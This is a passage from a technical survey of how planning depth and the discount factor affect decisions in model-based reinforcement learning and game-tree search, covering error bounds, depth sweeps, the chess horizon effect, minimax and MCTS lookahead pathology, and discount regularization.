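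Without the search error, the bracket is then $D(1-\gamma^H) + \varepsilon\gamma^H$, a weighted average of $D$ and $\varepsilon$. Searching deeper shifts weight from $\varepsilon$ to $D$, so the limit is lowest for the deepest possible search if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $D$, and for a single step if $D$ is larger. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a model that goes wrong once in a thousand steps has $D = 9.9$, which by this measure makes it as bad as a terminal value with errors of up to 9.9.

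If the denominator were $1-\gamma^H$, model error would contribute $2D$ to the bound at every depth, so the bound would never favor a shorter lookahead. Using that form for an agent that replans would therefore hide the harm of looking too far ahead.

### An example with an intermediate best depth

An intermediate depth can be best when model errors are small at first and then build up. A simulated robot, for example, may drift only slightly from its real position in the first few steps. Suppose that this drift makes each simulated reward less accurate than the one before by 0.05. Over $H$ steps, these errors add up to roughly $0.05H^2/2$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a terminal error of $\varepsilon$, the total error in a plan's score is about

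$$L(H) = 0.05\,\frac{H^2}{2} + 0.95^H\varepsilon.$$

| Depth | Model error | Total with $\varepsilon = 10$ | Total with $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.1 | **1.91** |
| 4 | 0.40 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.23 | **8.2** | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 13.6 | 10.7 |

Another step of lookahead is worthwhile as long as it removes more terminal error than it adds model error. The best depth is about 7 with $\varepsilon = 10$ and about 2 with $\varepsilon = 2$, so improving the terminal value favors a shorter lookahead. Improving the model favors a longer one: halving the model error while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 10 raises the best depth from 7 to 11.

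The total error changes little near the best depth but can be much larger at depths far above it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the total is within about 4 percent of its minimum at every depth from 4 to 10, but 66 percent above the minimum at a depth of 20. These numbers are only illustrative, because the curve adds up errors in scores, not losses in return.

### Measured depth sweeps

Experiments with an accurate simulation are consistent with the first part of this account. In one test, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* trained a value function on a simulated humanoid and then enlarged the humanoid's head. The planner simulated the new body correctly but still used the terminal value learned for the old one. A longer lookahead recovered some of the lost performance.

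With a learned model, extra depth stops helping sooner. Hong and colleagues tested depths of 2, 5 and 20 on simulated robots. Adding a learned terminal value improved the results at each depth, but a depth of 20 did about as well as a depth of 5. They contrast this with the gains in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* and attribute it to errors that compound over longer simulations.

*HaM-World* (2026) gives a more detailed sweep of planning depth. Its agent, like TD-MPC2, learns a latent model, a reward function and a value function. It also has a memory of past observations, and part of its model has a structure taken from the physics of energy. It plans six steps ahead with the cross-entropy method. After training the agent on each of four simulated tasks, the researchers froze the networks and varied only the planning depth. They separately measured how far the model's predictions had drifted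 after 20 steps, as a squared error in latent space.

| Task | Return at depth 6 | Best depth (return) | Return at depth 20 | Prediction error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 (63.6) | 61.7 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 (196.2) | 168.1 | 9.45 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 (254.0) | 36.0 | 11.55 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 (150.6) | 126.0 | 14.05 |

The best depth was between 6 and 14 on every task. Compared with a depth of 6, a depth of 20 reduced the return by 9 percent on Cheetah Run, 16 percent on Reacher Easy and 86 percent on Finger Spin, and planning took more than three times as long. Only Cartpole Swingup did better at 20 than at 6, by 2.8 points, or 5 percent. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs at depth 6, whereas the loss on Finger Spin is far too large to be due to chance.

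The two tasks with the lowest prediction errors did best with deeper lookahead than the other two, as expected if model error limits how far a planner should look. With only four tasks, this is weak evidence, and the match is imperfect, since Finger Spin lost much more than Reacher Easy despite a smaller prediction error. The sweep also cannot separate model error from search error. The planner sampled the same number of plans at every depth, although a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a 6-step plan, so part of the loss may come from failing to find the best-scoring plans. The agent had also collected all its training data with a depth of 6, which may favor depths near 6.

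Prediction error grows faster in some models than in others. On Finger Spin, the error of *HaM-World* rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after twenty, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.48 to 3.90. The two latent spaces differ, so the growth is more informative than the absolute sizes. When a model's error is nearly constant, each extra step adds little error, so a longer lookahead could be worthwhile even if the model's short predictions are worse. The researchers did not vary TD-MPC2's depth to test this.

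Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 with lookahead depths of 1 and 3 on a running task for a humanoid with 61 controls. The version with a depth of 3 had higher returns later in training. Depth also affected what data the agent collected and how its value errors grew during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth on planning.

### Setting the depth by local uncertainty

A single depth is a compromise if the model or the terminal value is more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the depth to the model's accuracy around each state. The method computes training targets for a value function rather than choosing actions, but both uses require deciding how far to trust a simulation.

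Their starting point is a bound that follows the actual path of the agent. For a given policy, replacing the real transitions with simulated ones changes an $H$-step value estimate by at most

$$K\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s_t)\big].$$

In a deterministic environment, $W(s_t)$ is the distance between the real next state and the predicted one. The constant $K$ limits how steeply the estimated value can change from one state to another. The sum has the same form as a return, with prediction errors in place of rewards, so an agent can use temporal-difference learning on the data it already has to learn a function $\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)$ that estimates the total model error over the next $h$ steps from state $s$.

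Xiao and colleagues could not set a maximum for this error, because $K$ is unknown. They instead computed value estimates at every depth from 0 to a maximum depth and averaged them, with weights proportional to $e^{-\hat{\mathcal E}(s,h)/\tau}$. The parameter $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favor depths with low error.

Xiao and colleagues first tested their adaptive-depth method in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. In the fourth room the average depth fell to zero, so the agent learned there from real experience alone. Learning with a fixed depth of 5 diverged, while the adaptive method learned faster than an agent without a model. On continuous control tasks where the agent had to learn the model during training, the adaptive method did no better than the baselines until they also restricted the model's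 training to the half of the data with the lowest estimated errors. A fixed depth of 1 did better than 3 or 5 on every one of these tasks.

The weights don't account for errors in the terminal value. If the model is perfect, all depths get equal weight, even though the deepest estimate depends least on the terminal value.

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) deals with the opposite case, in which the model is perfect but the value function may be wrong. The agent's environment changes without warning, for instance when a target speed shifts or one of a robot's joints stops working. The simulation is updated at once, but the value function still reflects the old environment. Looking far ahead adds no model error in this setting but takes a lot of computation, so the agent does it only where its value estimates seem unreliable.

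The agent uses two checks to decide how far to look ahead. If its several value networks disagree by more than a set amount, it plans to the full depth. Otherwise, at each state along its current plan, it compares the networks' average value estimate with the return it expects from the rest of the full-length plan, including the terminal value. It then looks ahead as far as the last state where the two differ by more than a threshold. The second check is necessary because disagreement between networks reveals unfamiliar states but not outdated values. After the world changes, all the networks may agree on a value that is no longer right.

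In a hopping task with a changing target speed, the adaptive agent earned an average reward of 0.48 per step. The agent from *Plan Online, Learn Offline* earned 0.57, plain MPC earned $-0.30$, and a policy network trained without planning earned $-2.42$. The difference between 0.48 and 0.57 is within the spread across the adaptive agent's five runs. The benefit of adapting the depth was therefore lower computation at a similar reward.

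Most agents have errors in both the model and the terminal value. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes choosing the plan and the lookahead depth together. The planner estimates each plan's value separately at each depth and ranks these estimates by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty for its uncertainty. In principle, this shortens the lookahead where the model is uncertain and lengthens it where the terminal value is uncertain. Evers presents the idea as future work and illustrates it with a single state of one task. The planner that the thesis tests in full averages over depths instead.

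The penalty is essential to such a method. Without it, a planner that took the highest estimate across all depths would give every plan several chances to be overrated, adding to the optimizer's curse that already comes from comparing plans.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

The bounds depend on $\varepsilon$, the largest terminal error in any state, even one that no plan can reach. They also include errors that cannot affect a decision, such as a constant offset in $\hat V$. A tighter version replaces $2\varepsilon$ with the difference between the highest and lowest error among the end states the planner can reach. This removes the effect of the offset, but it still assumes the planner chooses the most overrated end state and the best plan leads to the most underrated one.

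The loss depends on whether errors change the order of the plans. *HaM-World* tested this in 600 situations by giving its own model and TD-MPC2 the same 64 candidate plans and comparing their choices with the real results. Its own model picked the best plan 33 percent of the time, with an average regret of 0.33, while TD-MPC2 did so 15 percent of the time, with an average regret of 0.67. Larger errors in predicted rewards tended to go with larger regret, but the correlation was 0.47, so the size of the errors explained less than a quarter of the variation in regret. Because the test used a fixed set of plans, it leaves out the larger errors that a continuing search can find.

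The limit also doesn't depend on how many plans the planner compares, because it already assumes that the search finds the largest possible error. A real search comes closer to this worst case as it reaches more states, so over the first few steps, looking further ahead can lower the limit while raising the average overestimate. Take again the planner with five actions at each step and equally good end states, but with independent terminal errors uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible overestimate of the winning plan falls from 0.99 at a depth of 1 to 0.97 at a depth of 3, while the average overestimate rises from 0.66 to 0.95. At greater depths, the average falls along with the limit.

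## Game programs that search deeper and choose worse moves

A chess program looks ahead with a perfect simulation, because the rules fix the result of every move. It uses a static evaluation as the terminal value to score the positions where its search stops. Worst-case bounds favor greater depth when the simulation is perfect, and deeper search usually does produce better chess. But researchers found in the 1970s and 1980s that a fixed evaluation can badly mislead a correct search, and that in some artificial games a deeper search is less likely to find the right move.

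The programs in this section use minimax search. They follow the possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth, counted in plies (one ply is a move by one player). They then score the final positions and work backwards, assuming that the program picks the move with the highest score and its opponent picks the move with the lowest.

### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to errors that arise where a search stops. The program misses anything that happens after the last ply unless its static evaluation detects it. For example, a program that searches one ply and counts material will capture a defended rook with its queen, because the search ends before the opponent recaptures.

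The usual remedy is quiescence search, in which the program keeps searching past the depth limit but considers only captures. The player to move can either capture or stop and accept the current material balance. This exposes the loss of the queen, but it misses threats that reappear after a non-capturing move.

*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a position where a white bishop attacks a black rook along the board's long diagonal. Black has enough pawns to win easily even without the rook. Suppose Black's program searches one ply, then follows captures, and counts a rook as 5 points and a pawn as 1.

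1. After an ordinary move, White takes the rook, so the score is −5. If Black moves a pawn to f6, it blocks the diagonal. The bishop takes the pawn, Black has nothing to capture, and the search stops at −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn.
2. From f6 the bishop attacks the rook again. The program compares −5 with −1 once more and puts a second pawn in the way, on e5. The bishop takes it.
3. Black loses a third pawn on d4 in the same way.
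4. Black loses a fourth pawn on c3. The rook is still under attack, and the game is now a draw.

Like the agent that always postponed its work, the program repeats its mistake because it makes every decision with the same faulty estimate.

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example with a three-ply search. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. If the bishop retreats immediately, the search finds the black pawn advance that traps it. If White first offers a pawn and Black takes it, the bishop's retreat becomes the third ply and the pawn advance falls just outside the search. Quiescence search ignores the advance because it is not a capture, so the bishop seems safe at the cost of a pawn. On the next move, the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position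 into a hopeless one.

The horizon effect can also create false gains. In another of Berliner's examples, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A program that searches five plies finds that it can exchange pawns and rooks first, so that the knight arrives on the fifth ply. Black's pawn move then falls beyond the search depth, and the program commits to the exchanges for an advantage that lasts one move.

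Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 guarded against such errors by extending its preferred line by two plies to see whether the advantage survived. Berliner objected that this exposes a threat one move away but not one that takes two moves, and that "merely shifting the horizon" is not an adequate cure. His own program applied the same rules in the quiescence search as in the main search. He also proposed recording every threat that the main search discovers and looking for it again at the end. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that many later programs also search further after a check. Friedel reports that current programs solve the rook position in a second or two.

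### How minimax can amplify errors

The horizon effect is a fault in particular positions, whereas lookahead pathology means that searching deeper lowers the average quality of decisions across a class of games.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that every position is either won or lost for the player to move, that the player always has two moves, and that the evaluation misjudges each position 10 percent of the time, independently. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work out the chance that a one-ply search misjudges a position:

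| The player's two moves | What has to go wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | The evaluation misjudges both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| One wins, one loses | It misjudges only the winning move | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both lose | It misjudges at least one | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |

Searching reduces the error in won positions but nearly doubles it in lost ones, where a single overrated move is enough to make the position look won. This is a simple case of the optimizer's curse. On the next ply the opponent chooses, so a single move overrated in the opponent's favor is enough to make a won position look lost.

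The average error depends on how common lost positions are. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints an analysis from 1980 that assumes the same share $k$ of lost positions at every depth. With $b$ moves per position, a position is lost if all $b$ moves leave the opponent in a won position, so $k = (1-k)^b$. With two moves, $k$ is 0.382. Both moves then lose in 38 percent of positions, one wins in 47 percent and both win in 15 percent, so the average error rises from 10 percent to 11.7 percent after one ply. For small errors, Beal's analysis implies that each ply multiplies the error by about

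$$\frac{bk}{1-k}.$$

| Moves per position | Share of lost positions | Error multiplied per ply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 2.82 |

With 40 moves per position, an error rate of 0.1 percent grows to about 0.8 percent in two plies.

A program can misjudge positions and still choose good moves. Zuckerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko on the endgame of king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but the decisions better. The errors were similar across the positions being compared, so they largely cancelled out. Independent errors do not cancel in this way, and when one of two moves wins and the other loses, the chance of choosing the wrong one approaches 50 percent as the search deepens, according to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number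 Minimax Model* (2004).

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that deeper search can lead to worse moves in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. A natural way to evaluate a position is to count the ones still on the board. With this evaluation, deeper search tended to improve the choice of move when seven or fewer moves were left. With more moves left, it increasingly made the choice worse, unless the search came close to the end of the game.

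### Why chess mostly escapes

Using simulated games, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied how several factors combine to cause pathology. It was most likely under three conditions:

- **High branching.** With more moves per position, there are more chances for one misjudged move to determine the result.
- **Low similarity between nearby positions.** In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board have nothing in common. In many other games, positions one move apart have similar values, and an evaluation that misjudges one tends to misjudge the other. If two losing moves were always misjudged together, the 19 percent in the calculation above would fall to 10 percent.
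- **Coarse evaluations.** An evaluation with few distinct values often gives several moves the same score after a deep search, so the program has to choose among them at random.

Chess has a high branching factor, with 30 or more moves in a typical position. But a single move leaves most of the board unchanged, and chess evaluations distinguish many degrees of advantage. When Beal added clusters of neighboring positions with equal values to the 1980 model, deeper search helped.

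Pearl proposed another explanation, based on early endings such as a blunder that loses at once, which the program can score exactly. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a related idea by running one game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search was harmful when the function recognized wins only at the end of the game, but not when it recognized them at various depths. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argue that deeper search helps if errors become less probable as the search deepens. This cannot hold for every game, since the evaluation in Pearl's game also becomes much more accurate toward the end, yet deeper search still does harm there.

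Deeper search can also lead to worse moves in real games. Nau and colleagues found this pathology in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions in the chess endgames they studied, although deeper search helped overall. In a modified version of the African board game kalah, the pathology occurred throughout the game when the branching factor was high enough.

Zuckerman and colleagues built a version of minimax that can reduce the damage by keeping an error estimate with each score. The program uses a position's direct evaluation when searching below it would give a less reliable score. In Pearl's game, with an evaluation that was wrong 20 percent of the time, this program made over 20 percent more correct decisions than ordinary minimax at a depth of seven plies. However, the method assumes that errors are independent, and it has to examine positions that a standard chess program can skip.

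### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which does not search every line to the same depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested its most common form, UCT. This method adds one position at a time to its search tree and records the average score of all the positions it has examined below each move. To decide where to search next, it picks the move with the highest value of

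$$\bar Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the move's average score from the point of view of the player to move, $n$ is the number of visits to the position and $n_a$ is the number of visits to the move. A larger constant $c$ spreads the search more evenly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. Every move from a losing position loses, while a winning position has one move that preserves the win and others that each lose it with a probability called the critical rate. Using the chess engine Stockfish, they estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. They drew the evaluations for the artificial games from the range of scores Stockfish gave to won and lost chess positions.

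The experiments varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the source of the evaluations and the constant $c$. Each combination was tested on 500 generated games, with UCT choosing the first move after 10 to 100,000 search steps. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search spread widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. Ordinary minimax had the same problem, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

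Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can fail in this way even with a perfect evaluation, if the critical rate is 1 and $c$ is large enough to make the search spread evenly. The cause is the averaging. With two moves per position, their model gives the following share of positions won for the searching player:

| Plies after the first move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
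|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6 |

The difference halves with every ply, so the averages become harder to tell apart as the tree grows. With a critical rate of 0.5, the difference would still be 18 points after six plies. The averages give weight to blunders that a competent player would never make. This is not the optimizer's curse, because the evaluations contain no errors to select.

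The proof requires a very large constant $c$, about 233,000 for a search of 10,000 positions, although the scores lie between 0 and 1. The effect appeared in experiments at much smaller values, which makes them more relevant to practice. But the artificial games have the same critical rate throughout, whereas chess mixes positions with rates near 1 and near 0. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the problem occurs in real games. UCT showed little sign of the problem in Pearl's game.

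### Planning without an opponent

In a game, the program can't simply head for the position that its evaluation overrates most, because minimax assumes that the opponent will avoid that position if any alternative has a lower score. A planner acting alone has no opponent to keep it from reaching such a position.

Suppose that there are two actions at each step, that all end states are equally good, and that their evaluations have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average error in the winning score is then:

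| Steps or plies | Planner acting alone | Minimax against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| 3 | +0.78 | +0.32 |
| 4 | +0.88 | −0.12 |

In the game, the program's choices raise the score and the opponent's choices lower it, and the sign of the average error depends on who moves last.

Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions when there is no opponent. Nau and colleagues found this in 19.7 percent of positions in the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes it as a practical problem in route finding but a mostly theoretical one in minimax. Researchers disagree about which errors are to blame. *Thinking Too Much* describes a study of small artificial search trees in which estimates that never exceeded the true remaining cost prevented the problem, and a study of the 8-puzzle in which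 pessimistic estimates, which overstate that cost, prevented it.

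## Why a shorter planning horizon can beat the true one

Planning over a shorter horizon can improve an agent's decisions even when computation is unlimited. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model of their environment from limited data and then find the best policy in that model. These agents often performed better over the true, long horizon when they planned over a shorter one. But they shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor and had no learned terminal value, so the result doesn't directly cover a planner that reduces its lookahead depth and relies on $\hat V$ for the rest.

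### Two discount factors

The task has an evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which researchers use to measure a policy's return. The agent plans with a guidance discount factor, $\gamma$, which can be lower. It estimates from its data how often each action in each state leads to each next state. It then treats this estimated model as exact and computes the model's optimal policy under $\gamma$. The planning loss is the difference between the best policy's return and this policy's return in the real environment, both measured with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

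When the model is exact, the only possible benefit of a lower $\gamma$ is less computation, and the policy may be worse. Estimating the model adds a second source of loss, which a lower $\gamma$ reduces.

### Fewer policies that could be optimal

An estimated model contains chance errors, so an agent that picks the policy that looks best under the model is subject to the optimizer's curse. The number of options in this case is the number of policies that some error could make look best.

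Jiang and colleagues therefore count the policies that are optimal under $\gamma$ for at least one possible transition model, with the rewards held fixed. At $\gamma = 0$, barring ties, the only such policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Errors in the estimated transitions cannot affect this policy, because it ignores transitions.

Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some model. Suppose a policy is optimal in one model when $\gamma = 0.5$. Now suppose the model changes so that at each step the state stays the same with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. These delays exactly offset an increase in $\gamma$ to 0.9. With both changes, every policy's value is five times what it was, so the same policy is still optimal.

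For $\gamma$ close to 1, the set contains nearly every policy. For almost any policy, there is a model in which following it leads to the most rewarding state and any deviation leads permanently to a worse one. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies can be optimal, provided the highest available reward isn't the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

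The discount factor thus controls complexity, much like the number of terms in a curve fitted to noisy points. A more flexible curve fits those points better but may predict new ones worse.

### The bound on planning loss

Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has $n$ observed transitions for every pair of state and action. Let $|\Pi_\gamma|$ be the number of policies that could be optimal under $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is at most

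$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The bias term is the largest amount by which a lower discount factor can understate value. A reward of $R_{\max}$ at every step is worth $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ under the true discount factor and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ under the lower one, and the bias term is the difference.

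The estimation term comes from sampling error. For a single policy, state and action, the average value of the next state over $n$ samples differs from the true average by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the range of possible values, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The logarithm makes the guarantee hold for all states, actions and potentially optimal policies at once. The errors recur at every step, which adds a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the bounds on lookahead depth.

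Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective planning horizon, and take $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. The bound then has the simple form $100 - h + ch^2$, where $c$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. For an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, at 95 percent confidence and with all 1,024 policies counted, it is lowest at these horizons:

| Samples per state and action | Best effective horizon | Best $\gamma$ | Bound on the loss |
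|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 95.2 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 84.8 |
| 1,090,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 |

The best horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data. But no policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound is almost useless for estimating the size of the loss until the agent has a very large data set. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the bias term is exact in a trivial case and usually very loose in practice.

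### Experiments on random environments

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of five next states, with random probabilities, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each environment they generated 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They planned with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss under $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$.

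The average best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. The best $\gamma$ also rose with more data in nearly every individual environment. These data sets contain only 2.5 to 25 transitions per state-action pair on average, and for that little data the bound is lowest at $\gamma = 0$. The theory therefore correctly predicts that the best $\gamma$ rises with more data, but it exaggerates how short the horizon should be.

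A related test compared each policy's return in the estimated model with its return in the real environment. As $\gamma$ rose, the return in the model kept improving, while the real return improved and then got worse. Planners that search too long for a high-scoring plan show the same pattern.

The random environments probably favor short horizons. Every action can lead to half of the states, so the effect of a single decision on the agent's position fades within a few steps. In a maze, a wrong turn can matter for much longer.

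An agent does not know its best $\gamma$ in advance. Jiang and colleagues tried choosing it by three-fold cross-validation. They estimated a model from two thirds of the data, planned in it with each candidate $\gamma$, and scored the resulting policies in a model estimated from the remaining third. Fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some data sizes, while cross-validation came close to the best of them at every size. The scores can be biased on small data sets, because a model built from few transitions contains too little randomness and can make a short-sighted policy look good.

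They also varied lookahead depth directly, using UCT on a simulated task in which a robot collects rock samples. The simulator was accurate, but UCT sampled only a limited number of trajectories from it. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. As with a lower $\gamma$, the agent ignored rewards beyond its horizon.

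Experience from other tasks can replace some of the missing data. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a sequence of 15 similar tasks, with five samples per state-action pair in each. The agent combined its estimate of each new task's model with the average of its earlier models. The best $\gamma$ was below 0.5 at the start and above 0.7 once the agent had seen more tasks. When the tasks had little in common, the best value stayed near 0.5. A schedule that raised $\gamma$ over the sequence did better than any fixed value.

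### Environments where the far future matters less

The bias term depends only on the discount factors and the largest reward. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that such bounds are loose because they ignore the structure of the environment. For example, if actions have no effect on later states, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ loses nothing, even though the bias term is largest at $\gamma = 0$.

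They build on Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, who used two measures of structure. One is $\kappa$, the largest difference in value between two states under the short-horizon policy. The other, here called $d$, is the largest total variation distance between the next states that two actions in the same state can produce. It is 0 if actions have no influence and 1 if they can lead to entirely different states. The bias is then at most

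$$\frac{\kappa\, d\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})\,(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-d))}.$$

With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.6$ and both measures equal to 0.5, this limit is 19, compared with 97.5 for the original bias term. Lefebvre and Durand tightened it further by counting only states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions, and they derived a similar limit for the estimation error. Calculating these limits requires knowing the true environment, so they can guide the choice of $\gamma$ but not determine it.

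Their main finding is that the discount factor above which the optimal policy stops changing tended to fall as the agent's observations of the state became coarser. They tested this in 10,000 random environments with 10 states each, merging the states into fewer and fewer observations. With a single observation for all states, the threshold was $\gamma = 0$.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensor readings, the highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, lower discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise the agent failed at every factor.

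### A lower discount factor as doubt about the model

Researchers now call the technique discount regularization, a name that comes from *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, proved that it yields the same policy as a particular change to the model. Suppose the agent keeps the true discount factor but assumes that at each step, with probability

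$$\epsilon = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}},$$

it lands in a state drawn from some fixed distribution, whatever it does. Such a jump is worth the same after every action, so it adds a constant to all values and cannot affect a choice. It only reduces the weight of the predicted next state by a factor of $1-\epsilon$, exactly as a lower discount factor does. Planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore amounts to assuming that the model's prediction is irrelevant 9 percent of the time.

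Hu and colleagues show that the policy is also optimal when an adversary picks the distribution of these jumps. In this sense, a lower discount factor is a form of pessimism. When the recorded data in their experiments were scarce or covered the environment poorly, lowering the discount factor helped methods that already included other forms of pessimism. With plentiful data, it could help methods that had no other safeguard.

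However, this kind of doubt is the same for every state and action, even though the model's errors vary. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding one imaginary transition for every ten real ones. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary transitions, while one it has tried ten times gets only one. Rathnam and colleagues point out that this is backwards, because the estimate for the rarely tried action is less reliable. In their tests, adding the same number of imaginary transitions to every state and action worked better than lowering the discount factor.

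A lower $\gamma$ can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) included a task with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. As more of the data came from the optimal policy, neither discount regularization nor the two alternatives improved on planning with the plain estimated model. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) adds that lowering the discount factor is not feasible in long tasks with sparse rewards. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away has a discounted value of less than $10^{-11}$.

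### Lowering gamma compared with lowering H

Planning with a lower $\gamma$ is equivalent to stopping the simulation at a random time and counting everything afterwards as zero. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the simulation stops after each step with a probability of 9 percent, so it lasts 11 steps on average. The terminal value of zero is the same for every state, so it cannot draw the planner towards any particular one. A planner that reduces $H$ and keeps a learned $\hat V$ can still be drawn towards states that $\hat V$ overestimates.

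Suppose $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.95$ and the agent can choose among three plans. Plan A earns 3 immediately and nothing later. Plan B earns 10 after ten steps, so it is worth $10 \times 0.95^{10} = 5.99$. Plan C earns nothing, but the agent's model wrongly predicts a reward of 15 after twelve steps.

| Planner | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
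| 20 steps, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 3 | 5.99 | 8.11 | C | 0 |
| 20 steps, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 3 | 1.07 | 1.03 | A | 3 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\hat V = 0$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | A | 3 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\hat V$ learned from the same model | 3 | 5.99 | 8.11 | C | 0 |
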